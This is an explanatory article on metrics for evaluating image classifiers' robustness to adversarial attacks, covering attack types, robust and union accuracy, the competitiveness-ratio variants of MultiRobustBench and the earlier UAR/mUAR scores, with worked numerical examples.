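# Competitiveness and stability metrics for robustness across many attacks

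## Attacks, attack strength and robust accuracy

Competitiveness and stability metrics score how well a machine-learning model withstands inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. Researchers developed them mainly for image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label. A classifier can resist one kind of alteration well and fail easily against another, so a percentage measured against only one kind is a poor guide to its general resistance. The metrics condense results from many attacks into a few numbers.

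### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that looks normal to a person but has a small, deliberate change that makes the model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made a network misclassify images by adding a barely perceptible change, and the same change could cause errors in a second network trained on different images.

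The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, and the classifier's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture). Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, first works out how the model's loss, a numerical measure of its error, would respond to a small change in each pixel value. It then moves every value by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

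x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss.

Such tiny changes work because their effects add up across many values. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If one unit in a network sums these values with weights of average size 0.01, shifting each value by 0.03 in the worst direction changes the sum by 0.03 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.9. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. The problem remains, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

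### Attack types and the limit ε

An attack's type is the way it alters the input, and its strength is how much it may change the input. Within one type, the strength is the size limit ε. For example, an L2 attack with ε = 0.5 may replace an image with any other image within an L2 distance of 0.5 (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024, *Position*). Type and strength do not determine the procedure used to search for a damaging image within that limit, and some procedures search much better than others.

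The most common attack types measure the change to an image with a norm, a formula for the size of a list of numbers. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixel values, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and L∞ is the largest single change. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, commonly used limits on CIFAR-10 are 2000/255 (about 7.8) for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 (about 0.03) for L∞. An attack that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the L∞ limit, but its L2 size is about 1.7 and its L1 size is about 96, both well over their limits. Changing one value by 0.5 satisfies the L1 and L2 limits but is about 16 times the L∞ limit. Interpreting a value of ε therefore requires knowing the attack type, and two types with equal values of ε are not necessarily equally hard to resist.

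Work on these metrics repeatedly uses nine attack types from *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that tests each type at 20 strengths, for 180 attacks in all.

| Attack type | What the attack does | Range of ε |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | It limits the sum of all changes, so it can alter a few pixel values a lot. | 0 to 30 |
| L2 | It limits the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one. | 0 to 2.5 |
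| L∞ | It may change every pixel value, each by at most ε. | 0 to 0.1 |
| StAdv | It shifts pixels to slightly different positions and penalises uneven shifts. | 0 to 0.1 |
| Elastic | It also moves pixels, but first smooths the pattern of movement with a blur, so that the image warps. | 0 to 1 |
| ReColor | It maps colours to other colours and keeps the change similar in neighbouring pixels. | 0 to 0.1 |
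| L1 JPEG | It alters the frequency values in which the JPEG format stores an image, with an L1 limit. | 0 to 20 |
| L∞ JPEG | It alters the same frequency values with an L∞ limit. | 0 to 0.2 |
| LPIPS | It limits the change in how a trained network represents the image internally, a rough stand-in for what people notice. | 0 to 0.5 |

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack type at a given strength. If a classifier correctly labels nine of ten unmodified photographs, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an L∞ attack with ε = 8/255 can make it mislabel four of those nine, its robust accuracy against that attack is 50%.

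A photograph counts towards robust accuracy only if no permitted change fools the model, but checking every permitted change is infeasible for networks of realistic size. Researchers instead search for a change that fools the model and count the photographs on which the search fails. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a widely used public ranking of defences, stress that the result is an upper bound, because a weak search misses damaging changes and makes the model look more robust than it is. For example, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one CIFAR-10 classifier with three searches under the same limit, ε = 8/255. The fast gradient sign method left it with 56.1% accuracy. Projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient steps and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one,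 left 50.0% after 7 steps and 45.8% after 20.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. AutoAttack can still overestimate robust accuracy. It gave 18.5% for one model in the ranking, but Croce and colleagues lowered that figure to 7.4% by restarting one of the four attacks 30 times from random starting points.

### Adversarial training

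The standard defence is adversarial training: attack the model while it learns, and teach it the right answers for the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to clean and attacked images in training a classifier of handwritten digits, and its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into an optimisation problem with two nested parts:

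min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker finds the change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible for the current model. In the outer part, the defender adjusts the parameters θ to make that worst loss small. Training alternates between the two, one batch of images at a time. This procedure produced the network that kept 45.8% accuracy under the 20-step attack. The protection lowered accuracy on untouched images to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network in the same study.

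Training on one type of attack can also give little protection against other types. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 model on L∞ attacks with ε = 4/255. Its robust accuracy was 71.0% against L∞ attacks but averaged only 44.9% over L∞ and L1, which implies about 19% on L1 alone. Another model, trained on small rotations and shifts of the image, had zero robust accuracy against L∞ attacks.

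They also proved that in some settings no training method can avoid the conflict. Their proof uses an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, usually equal to the label, and many weak features, each shifted slightly towards it. A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands a small L∞ change, because no single value moves far, but an L1 attacker can concentrate the whole allowed change on that feature and flip it. A classifier that adds up the weak features can withstand the L1 attack, but a tiny L∞ change that shifts all of them the other way defeats it. For the attack strengths in the theorem, every possible classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, no better than always giving the same answer. Real images are far more complicated, so the theorem does not settle how severe the conflict is in practice, but it does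 give a reason to expect that one model may fall short of several specialists.

### The robustness curve

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against every ε for one attack type. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed it as a replacement for point-wise measures, such as robust accuracy at a single ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the curve's height at ε as the share of test images for which the smallest change that fools the model is larger than ε.

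Suppose two classifiers are tested on five photographs with an L∞ attack. Classifier A gets one photograph wrong even without an attack, and a change of 0.035 is needed to fool it on each of the other four. Classifier B is fooled by changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06. At the usual limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, A has a robust accuracy of 80% and B has 60%. At 0.04, A has dropped to zero and B is still at 60%. Someone who tested only at 8/255 would pick A and miss this drop.

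The accuracy of real models can also fall sharply once attacks pass a certain strength. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier at ε = 0.3 and found that its accuracy held up to that strength and dropped steeply soon after. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on L2 attacks that seemed to cope well with Elastic attacks too, until it was tested on larger distortions. Testing at a single strength has nevertheless been common. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) surveyed 22 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one value of ε. Scionis and colleagues still criticised benchmarks for this in July 2026.

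### What the defender knows

How impressive a robust accuracy is depends on whether the defender knew about the attack during training. Dai and colleagues express this as a game with a set K of attacks that may occur at test time, a tolerance γ, and a knowledge set, which contains the attacks the defender has information about during training. The defender trains a model on the training data, with no information about the attacks beyond the knowledge set. The defender wins if the model's error over K, divided by the lowest error that any available model could achieve over K, is at most γ. If the model's error is 60% and the lowest possible error is 40%, the ratio is 1.5, so the defender wins at a tolerance of 1.5 or more and loses at 1.2.

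Three settings follow from how the two sets overlap.

- Under full knowledge they are identical, as when a defender trains on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks and then faces exactly those.
- Under partial knowledge the defender knows some of the test-time attacks but not all. Dai and colleagues consider this the most realistic case for image classification, because known attacks stay available to an attacker while new ones keep appearing.
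- Under no knowledge the sets have nothing in common. A defender may have prepared for changes too faint to see and then meet an attacker who pastes a visible patch onto the picture.

The knowledge setting depends on both the model and the test. A model trained only on L∞ attacks is in the full-knowledge setting when tested on those attacks, the partial-knowledge setting when the test adds StAdv, and the no-knowledge setting when tested on StAdv alone. Attack strength matters as well as type. A defender who has prepared for L2 attacks up to 0.50 no longer has full knowledge if the test goes up to 0.51.

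### Average and union accuracy

The game requires a single error figure for a whole set of attacks. The simplest is based on average accuracy, the mean of the robust accuracies on the separate attacks. Union accuracy is stricter, since an input counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the set. Suppose a model classifies photographs 1 to 6 out of ten correctly under an L∞ attack, and photographs 4 to 9 correctly under a StAdv attack. Its robust accuracy is 60% on each attack, so its average accuracy is also 60%. It classifies only photographs 4, 5 and 6 correctly under both, so its union accuracy is 30%. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies, and is often lower.

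A model's average accuracy across attacks can hide a near-total failure. One of Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifiers, trained on L∞ attacks, averaged 45.8% over L∞ attacks and rotations with shifts, but its union accuracy was 0.2%. They regard union accuracy as the more natural measure for security because a real attacker will choose whatever works on each input. An attacker who can also blend attacks is stronger still. When they allowed blends of an L∞ change with a rotation and shift, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model fell to 56.0%, from a union accuracy of 65.7%. Recent models still show a large difference between robustness to one norm and robustness to several. In *Auto-ART* (2026), the worst-case gap across norms averaged 23.5 percentage points over ten leading CIFAR-10 entries from RobustBench.

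Both summaries can mislead when the set contains one very hard attack. The invented figures below cover four attacks. The best robust accuracy any model can reach is 60% on each of the first three. Defences P and Q are tested against an attack 4 so hard that no model exceeds 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. Defence R is tested against a different fourth attack, on which 60% is attainable. The example also assumes that any image classified correctly under attack 4 is classified correctly under the other three.

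| Defence | Accuracy on each of attacks 1 to 3 | Accuracy on attack 4 | Best attainable on attack 4 | Average accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 10% | 10% | 47.5% | 10% |
| Q | 30% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| R | 60% | 10% | 60% | 47.5% | 10% |

P is as good as a defence can be, yet attack 4 lowers its average from 60% to 47.5% and limits its union accuracy to 10%. Q is half as accurate as P on three of the four attacks but has the same union accuracy. R has the same average and union accuracy as P, although it has a serious weakness that a better defence would fix. Dai and colleagues object more generally that if the best model on some attack can only guess, union accuracy cannot exceed the guessing rate for any defence in the comparison. An operator deciding whether to deploy P may still want to know its union accuracy, since a 90% failure rate is dangerous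 whatever its cause. But the figure is close to useless for someone trying to improve defences, because it doesn't separate the weakness of the defence from the difficulty of the attack.

Separating the two requires a reference accuracy for each attack. The competitiveness ratio divides the defence's accuracy by the best accuracy achieved on that attack. Neither summary shows a sharp drop in accuracy like classifier A's, either. The stability constant measures how steadily a defence degrades as attacks move beyond those it prepared for, by comparing changes in accuracy with changes in attack strength.

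## The competitiveness ratio: distance from the best result on each attack

The competitiveness ratio (CR) is a defence's robust accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy any available model can reach. If the best attainable accuracy on an attack is 50% and a defence reaches 40%, its CR on that attack is 80. With several attacks, the score also depends on how the results are combined. Dai and colleagues defined several variants, and the same defence can score very differently on each.

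### The general definition

CR(h; K) = 100 × acc(h, K) / acc*(K)

Here h is the defended model and K is the set of attacks tested. The numerator, acc(h, K), is one minus the model's error over K. The denominator, acc*(K), is one minus the lowest error that any available model achieves over K. The game between defender and attacker divides one of these errors by the other, whereas CR divides the accuracies. The formula does not require the defender to have known the attacks in K, so it applies under full, partial or no knowledge.

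"Error over the whole set" can mean three things. It can be the expected error, if the attacker uses each attack with a known frequency, which leads to the variant CR-exp. It can be the highest error on any one attack, which leads to CR-max. Or it can be a list of errors, one per attack, in which case the defender must keep each error within its own tolerance. The list leads to CR-ind-avg and CR-ind-worst, which compute a ratio for each attack and then take the average or the lowest.

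Nobody knows the true value of acc*, so Dai and colleagues substitute the accuracy of a model trained against the attack in question.

### Four variants, one example

Suppose a test has three attacks of increasing difficulty, with these invented results:

| Attack | Reference accuracy | Defence's accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 10% | 6% | 0.6 |

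The four variants give four different scores:

| Variant | What it computes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR-ind-avg | Mean of the ratios | 100 × (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 3 | 63.3 |
| CR-ind-worst | Smallest ratio | 100 × 0.4 | 40 |
| CR-exp | Mean accuracy divided by mean reference accuracy | 100 × 32.7 / 46.7 | 70 |
| CR-max | Lowest accuracy divided by lowest reference accuracy | 100 × 6 / 10 | 60 |

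CR-ind-avg and CR-exp can also use unequal weights. If an attacker used attack 2 in 80% of cases and the others in 10% each, CR-ind-avg would fall to 47. In their own benchmark, Dai and colleagues give equal weight to each of the 180 attacks and to one test on unmodified images. Each attack type accounts for about 11% of CR-ind-avg, while accuracy on unmodified images accounts for about 0.5%, so a defence could lose much of that accuracy with almost no direct effect on the score.

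When K contains a single attack type at several strengths, Dai and colleagues call the result single-CR. For example, if the reference accuracies at three strengths of StAdv are 90%, 60% and 30%, and a defence reaches 81%, 30% and 6%, the ratios are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Its single-CR is 53.3 if the ratios are averaged and 20 if the lowest is used. The CR-exp formula gives 65 for the same figures, and for a single attack type with equal weights it equals UAR, Kang and colleagues' earlier score. Scionis and colleagues have since compared whole robustness curves with the best of a pool of defences.

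Single-CR helps diagnose which attack types a defence handles poorly. Because every attack type has 20 strengths, the overall CR-ind-avg is almost exactly the mean of the nine single-CR averages. A defence with an overall score of 60 might score about 60 on every type, or 80 on six types and 20 on the other three. The benchmark's website plots the nine values as a bar chart, where the second pattern is easy to spot.

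### How the variants are related

CR-exp is also an average of the per-attack ratios, but one that gives more weight to easy attacks. Multiplying and dividing each accuracy by its reference accuracy shows this:

CR-exp = 100 × Σ acc(h, P) / Σ acc*(P) = 100 × Σ w(P) × acc(h, P) / acc*(P), where w(P) = acc*(P) / Σ acc*

P stands for one attack, and the sums run over all attacks in K. In the example, the weights are 80/140, 50/140 and 10/140, or about 57%, 36% and 7%. The defence did best on attack 1, which has the largest weight, so CR-exp (70) is higher than CR-ind-avg (63.3).

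In this example, one extra percentage point of accuracy on any attack adds 0.71 to CR-exp. The same gain adds 0.42 to CR-ind-avg if it comes on attack 1 and 3.33 if it comes on attack 3. A developer who wants a higher CR-ind-avg therefore has a reason to work on the hardest attacks, where each extra point of accuracy adds the most to the score.

The same property makes CR-ind-avg sensitive to errors in small reference accuracies. If the reference for attack 3 were 8% instead of 10%, CR-ind-avg would rise from 63.3 to 68.3, but CR-exp only from 70 to 71. Kang and colleagues, who used a ratio of sums for UAR, say this normalisation makes attacks of different strengths more comparable "in a stable way".

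CR-max can never be lower than CR-ind-worst. Let r be the smallest ratio.

1. For every attack P, acc(h, P) ≥ r × acc*(P) ≥ r × (the lowest reference accuracy).
2. The defence's lowest accuracy is therefore also at least r × (the lowest reference accuracy), and dividing by the lowest reference accuracy gives CR-max ≥ CR-ind-worst.

CR-max and CR-ind-worst can differ greatly because the two minima in CR-max may come from different attacks. Suppose the defence's accuracy on attack 2 drops from 20% to 5%. That is now its lowest accuracy, but the lowest reference accuracy is still 10%, on attack 3. CR-max compares 5% on attack 2 with 10% on attack 3 and gives 50. CR-ind-worst compares 5% with the 50% attainable on attack 2 and gives 10.

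For example, the invented defences P, Q and R from the previous section all have a union accuracy of 10%, although only P is as good as a defence can be.

| Defence | CR-ind-avg | CR-ind-worst | CR-exp | CR-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q | 62.5 | 50 | 52.6 | 100 |
| R | 79.2 | 16.7 | 79.2 | 16.7 |

CR-ind-worst distinguishes the three. CR-max gives Q a perfect score, because Q does as well as possible on the hardest attack and the calculation ignores the other three. CR-max has the same fault as union accuracy, since one very hard attack can hide the results on all the others.

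### Why the leaderboard uses per-attack ratios

MultiRobustBench has two leaderboards, one ranked by CR-ind-avg and the other by CR-ind-worst. Dai and colleagues chose these variants because they are easier to interpret. Both compare a defence with the best result on each attack, whereas CR-exp and CR-max combine the results across attacks before comparing them.

They also tested the alternatives and found that CR-exp gave higher scores than CR-ind-avg, and CR-max gave higher scores than CR-ind-worst. The proof above shows that CR-max cannot be lower than CR-ind-worst, but CR-exp can be lower than CR-ind-avg. Defence Q, for example, scores 52.6 on CR-exp and 62.5 on CR-ind-avg. CR-exp is higher only when a defence falls short of the reference by a larger proportion on hard attacks than on easy ones, as the real defences evidently did.

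The effect on the rankings was smaller. The top three defences for average performance were in the same order under CR-exp and CR-ind-avg. For worst-case performance, CR-max and CR-ind-worst also gave the same top three as each other, but in reverse order.

A more basic objection is to averaging ratios at all. *How not to lie with statistics*, a *Communications of the ACM* article on computer benchmarks, warns that the arithmetic mean of normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommends the geometric mean. For n attacks, that means multiplying the ratios together and taking the nth root. In the three-attack example, the product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.216, whose cube root is 0.6, for a score of 60. Under CR-ind-avg, changing the reference accuracies can change which of two defences ranks higher. The geometric mean prevents this because the reference accuracies cancel out when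 the two defences are compared.

The geometric mean has a serious drawback, because a defence with zero accuracy on even one attack scores zero overall. Robust accuracies of zero are common against strong enough attacks, so with 180 attacks many quite different defences could tie at zero. CR-exp uses the same reference total for every defence, and a single zero lowers the score only slightly. But it ranks defences in the same order as average accuracy, so dividing by the reference accuracies doesn't affect the ranking.

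### How to read a score

CR measures a model's accuracy relative to the reference accuracy on each attack, so a model with a CR of 65 may classify far fewer than 65% of attacked images correctly. In the three-attack example, CR-ind-avg is 63.3 but the average accuracy is 32.7%. On a single hard attack, a defence with 9% accuracy scores 90 if the reference accuracy is 10%.

Competitiveness ratios are easy to confuse with accuracies. In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues write that the best approach in the benchmark has a robustness of 3.30% against the worst-case attack. That figure is its CR-ind-worst, which means its accuracy is 3.30% of the reference accuracy. If the reference accuracy were 60%, for example, the approach's accuracy would be about 2%. The mistake doesn't weaken their point, since the true accuracy on that attack can't be higher than 3.30%.

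A program can also earn points by guessing. One that labels every picture "cat" is right on 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes, and no attack can change its answer. In the three-attack example, its CR-ind-avg would be 44.2, mostly because 10% accuracy earns a perfect score on attack 3. Its CR-ind-worst would be 12.5, and it would be at least 10 for any set of attacks, since no reference accuracy exceeds 100%. A CR-ind-worst below 10 on CIFAR-10 therefore means that some attack makes the model less accurate than this program.

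CR can exceed 100 in practice, although its theoretical maximum is 100 because no model can beat the best available one. The reference is a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and a larger or better-trained defence may beat it. If the reference reaches 50% on an attack and the defence reaches 55%, the ratio is 1.1 and the score is 110. Dai and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the metric can then reflect improvements from better network design. But a ratio above 1 on one attack can also offset a weakness on another. If the reference accuracy is 50% on each of two attacks, a defence with 65% on one and 35% on the other has a CR-ind-avg of 100, the same as a defence that matches the reference on both.

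A score below 100 does not prove that a better defence is possible. Suppose only three models exist for a test with two attacks. Two are specialists, each with 80% accuracy on its own attack and 20% on the other, and the third has 60% on both. Read literally, the general definition compares a defence with the one model that does best over the whole set of attacks. By average accuracy that is the third model, so it would score 100. But the formulas for all four variants use the best accuracy on each attack separately, which is 80% both times, so the third model scores 75 even though no model reaches 80% on both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved that such a conflict between attacks is unavoidable in some settings, and there part of the shortfall comes from the conflict rather than from a fault in the defence.

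A perfect score doesn't guarantee safety against an attacker who can switch attacks from one image to the next, either. The model in the previous section had 60% accuracy under each of two attacks but a union accuracy of only 30%. If 60% is the reference accuracy for both attacks, that model scores 100 on all four variants of CR, because even the worst-case variants measure accuracy under one attack at a time. Dai and colleagues present CR-ind-worst as a remedy for the way one hard attack distorts union accuracy, but a defender who faces a flexible attacker still needs the union accuracy as well.

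### Ratio or difference?

Another way to compare a defence with the best result is to subtract its accuracy from the best attainable accuracy. A defence with 5% accuracy where 10% is attainable and one with 45% where 90% is attainable both have a ratio of 0.5, but the first falls short by 5 percentage points and the second by 45. On 1,000 attacked images, these gaps amount to 50 and 450 avoidable errors.

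On any single attack, the two methods always agree about which defence is better, because the points lost equal acc* × (1 − ratio) and acc* is the same for every defence. They can disagree once there are several attacks. Consider two invented defences, S and T:

| Defence | Attack 1 (reference 90%) | Attack 2 (reference 10%) | CR-ind-avg | CR-ind-worst | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 88% | 5% | 73.9 | 50 | 5 points |
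| T | 50% | 10% | 77.8 | 55.6 | 40 points |

T scores higher than S on both leaderboard metrics, although it is 38 points less accurate on attack 1 and only 5 points more accurate on attack 2. T has a perfect ratio on attack 2, but its accuracy there is no better than guessing among ten classes. Almost anyone choosing a model to use would prefer S, so the difference in accuracy is a better guide here than the ratio.

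Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, studied a related problem, where the data a model is used on differ from its training data. They define a model's regret as its loss minus the lowest attainable loss, and choose the model whose largest regret is smallest, rather than the usual choice of the model whose largest loss is smallest.

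One of their examples shows how subtracting the best attainable loss can change a comparison. The task is to estimate an average, with squared error as the loss. In one dataset every number is 0.1, and in the other the numbers are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the true averages are 0.1 and 0.5. Only two estimates are allowed, 0.3 and 0.6. The losses for 0.3 are 0.04 and 0.29, and those for 0.6 are 0.25 and 0.26. Judged by largest loss, 0.6 is slightly better, but most of the loss on the second dataset comes from random noise that no estimate could remove. Regret subtracts the lowest loss that either allowed estimate achieves on each dataset. By this measure 0.3 is much better, with a largest regret of 0.03 against 0.21. The noisy dataset is like a very hard attack in a robustness test, and the subtraction removes its influence.

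Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where regret misleads. Translated into accuracies on two datasets, with a one-point gap filled in for the small unspecified one in their example, the three available models are:

| Model | Accuracy on dataset 1 | Accuracy on dataset 2 | Largest loss against the best model | Smallest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 60 points | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 50 points | 0.17 |
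| 3 | 49% | 60% | 51 points | 0.49 |

Regret selects model 2, which is one point better than model 3 on the first dataset but 50 points worse on the second. CR-ind-worst, which uses the smallest ratio, selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. Either method can choose badly, as the ratio did with S and T.

Both comparisons have a long history in other fields. Andrew, Barman and colleagues (2015), in *A Tale of Two Metrics*, studied algorithms that make a series of decisions as costs change. One research community subtracts the cost of the best fixed decision, and another divides by the cost of the best changing sequence of decisions. (The second measure, called the "competitive ratio", is a ratio of costs, so a lower value is better, unlike CR.) They proved that no algorithm can do well on both measures in the long run. The conflict remains when both measures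 subtract, so the difference between subtracting and dividing does not explain it. One cause is that the two communities compare against different optima. For CR too, whether a defence is compared with one all-round model or with a set of specialised models can matter as much as whether the comparison subtracts or divides.

A ratio of accuracies suits a researcher who wants to know how much of the attainable robustness a method has achieved, particularly when the attacks differ greatly in difficulty, while a difference suits someone who will bear the consequences of each error and wants to know how many a better defence would prevent. Dai and colleagues' game uses a ratio of errors, which can vary widely even when CR is the same. If a defence reaches 5% accuracy where 10% is attainable, CR is 50 and the errors are 95% and 90%, a ratio of about 1.06. If it reaches 45% where 90% is attainable,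 CR is still 50, but the errors are 55% and 10%, a ratio of 5.5. With a tolerance of 1.5, the defender wins the first game and loses the second.

These comparisons don't settle whether a model is good enough to use. A fixed limit on errors addresses that question more directly, and later work by the same research group uses one. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, set a maximum loss over all the attacks known so far, with a looser limit for a short period after a new attack appears. They report accuracy on each attack, average accuracy and union accuracy, without dividing by a reference. One CIFAR-10 model, trained only on L2 attacks, had a union accuracy of 1.24% over L2, StAdv, L∞ and ReColor attacks. Adding a penalty during training for large changes in the network's output under attack raised this to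 31.27%. Even if that is close to the best attainable result, an attacker who can choose among the four attacks still defeats the improved model on more than two-thirds of the images.

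## The earlier UAR score and its matching of attack strengths

Four years before MultiRobustBench, Kang and colleagues had already divided a defence's accuracy by the accuracy of models trained against the attack. Their score, UAR (unforeseen attack robustness), covers one attack type at six strengths, and a second score, mUAR, averages UAR over six attack types. They also devised a way to choose the strengths so that each attack type gives a test of similar difficulty. MultiRobustBench has no such step and spaces its 20 values of ε evenly. (In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues use "UAR" for the general problem of resisting unforeseen attacks, not for this score.)

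### From ATA to mUAR

The reference accuracy in UAR is called Adversarial Training Accuracy (ATA). It is the best accuracy that adversarial training against an attack type A reaches when the attack has strength ε:

ATA(A, ε) = max over ε′ of Acc(A, ε, model trained on A at strength ε′)

Acc is robust accuracy. The training strength ε′ may differ from the test strength ε, because training at another strength sometimes works better. Kang and colleagues fix the network design for each dataset, using ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 of its 1,000 classes, and ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10. They recommend using the same ATA values for defences with other designs, so that scores stay comparable. Because they published these values, anyone can compute a UAR with six tests and no training.

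For a model M and strengths ε₁ to ε₆, the score is a ratio of sums:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

The example below uses the real ATA values for L∞ attacks on ImageNet-100 and an invented defence. It gives ε on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so 8 means 8/255.

| | ε = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | 84.6% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 66.9% | 40.1% | 12.9% | 362.8 |
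| Defence | 80% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 225 |

The UAR is 100 × 225 / 362.8, or 62.0. Dividing both sums by six turns them into mean accuracies, which gives the CR-exp formula.

In a summary published by OpenAI, Kang and colleagues write that a model with a UAR near 100 does about as well as a defence designed with prior knowledge of the attack. Even models trained against the attack they are tested on fall short of 100, because each ATA value can come from a different model. The best L∞-trained model scored 89.1 on L∞ attacks. Training at ε = 16 had lowered its accuracy on unmodified images to 74.5%, so it could hardly match the ATA of 84.6% at ε = 1.

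The overall score is the plain mean of six UARs:

mUAR = [UAR(L1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor)] / 6

The JPEG attack here is the version with an L∞ limit. Fog and Snow draw simulated weather over the picture, and Gabor covers it with patterned noise. The score leaves out L∞ and L2 because defenders commonly train on them, and Kang and colleagues advise against training on any of the six attacks in the score. One model they tested was a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes simple random alterations into the training images without attacking the model. Its six UARs were 34.3, 38.8, 1.8, 28.6, 24.7 and 11.1, so its mUAR was 23.2.

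### Choosing the six strengths

Since values of ε are not comparable across attack types (the strongest attack in the test has ε = 32 for L∞ and 612,000 for L1), Kang and colleagues compare strengths through ATA, in four steps:

1. The lower limit is the largest ε at which an adversarially trained model does about as well as an ordinary model does on unmodified images. For ImageNet-100 they required an accuracy within 3 points of 87%.
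2. The upper limit is the smallest ε that either pushes an adversarially trained model below 25% accuracy or produces images that confuse people.
3. Starting from the lower limit, ε doubles until it reaches the upper limit. They train models at these strengths and compute the ATA at each one.
4. Out of all possible sets of six strengths, they pick the one whose ATA values are closest to those of L∞, adding up the six absolute differences.

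For Gabor, the limits were 6.25 and 3,200, which gave ten candidate strengths and 210 possible sets of six. The chosen set was 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. The table compares the results for the six types in mUAR with L∞. The last two columns follow from the published ATA values.

| Attack type | ATA, weakest to strongest attack (%) | Mean ATA (%) | Total difference from L∞ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
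| L∞ | 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1, 12.9 | 60.5 | 0 |
| Gabor | 84.0, 79.8, 79.8, 66.2, 44.7, 14.6 | 61.5 | 13.5 |
| JPEG | 85.0, 83.2, 79.3, 72.8, 34.8, 1.1 | 59.4 | 27.6 |
| Elastic | 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0, 22.5 | 67.1 | 39.5 |
| L1 | 84.4, 82.7, 76.3, 68.9, 56.4, 36.1 | 67.5 | 42.4 |
| Snow | 84.0, 81.1, 77.7, 65.6, 59.5, 41.2 | 68.2 | 52.1 |
| Fog | 85.8, 83.8, 79.0, 68.4, 67.9, 64.7 | 74.9 | 86.8 |

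The match is close at the four weaker strengths but much looser at the greatest strength. A model trained on Fog still classifies 64.7% of images correctly there, presumably because thicker fog would have confused people too.

Without matching, the choice of range could determine the result. The invented defence above would have a UAR of 82 if the test had stopped at ε = 4, and 21 if it had used only the three stronger attacks. If one attack type were tested over a weak range and another over a strong range, the defence could seem far better at resisting the first, even if the two were equally hard to resist. Even within suitable limits, testing too many values in one part of the range would skew the score towards the results from that part.

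In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, an earlier study of 32 attacks, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem on real models. They deliberately cut down the ranges so that some attack types had stronger attacks than others, and the L1 and Elastic attacks then looked stronger than they did in the full results. They had no matching procedure beyond rough limits on the range, so they drew only conclusions that did not depend on how ε was spaced. One was that training on Elastic attacks with ε of 4 or more generally improved accuracy against Elastic attacks of that strength and reduced it against every other attack in the study. Matching through ATA makes it more reasonable to compress such a grid of results into one number per attack type.

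### More L∞ training, less general robustness

The best-known result from the original benchmark, first published in 2019, concerns L∞ adversarial training, then the most common defence. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-100 with increasingly strong L∞ attacks:

| Training | Accuracy on unmodified images | UAR on L∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ε = 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
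| ε = 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
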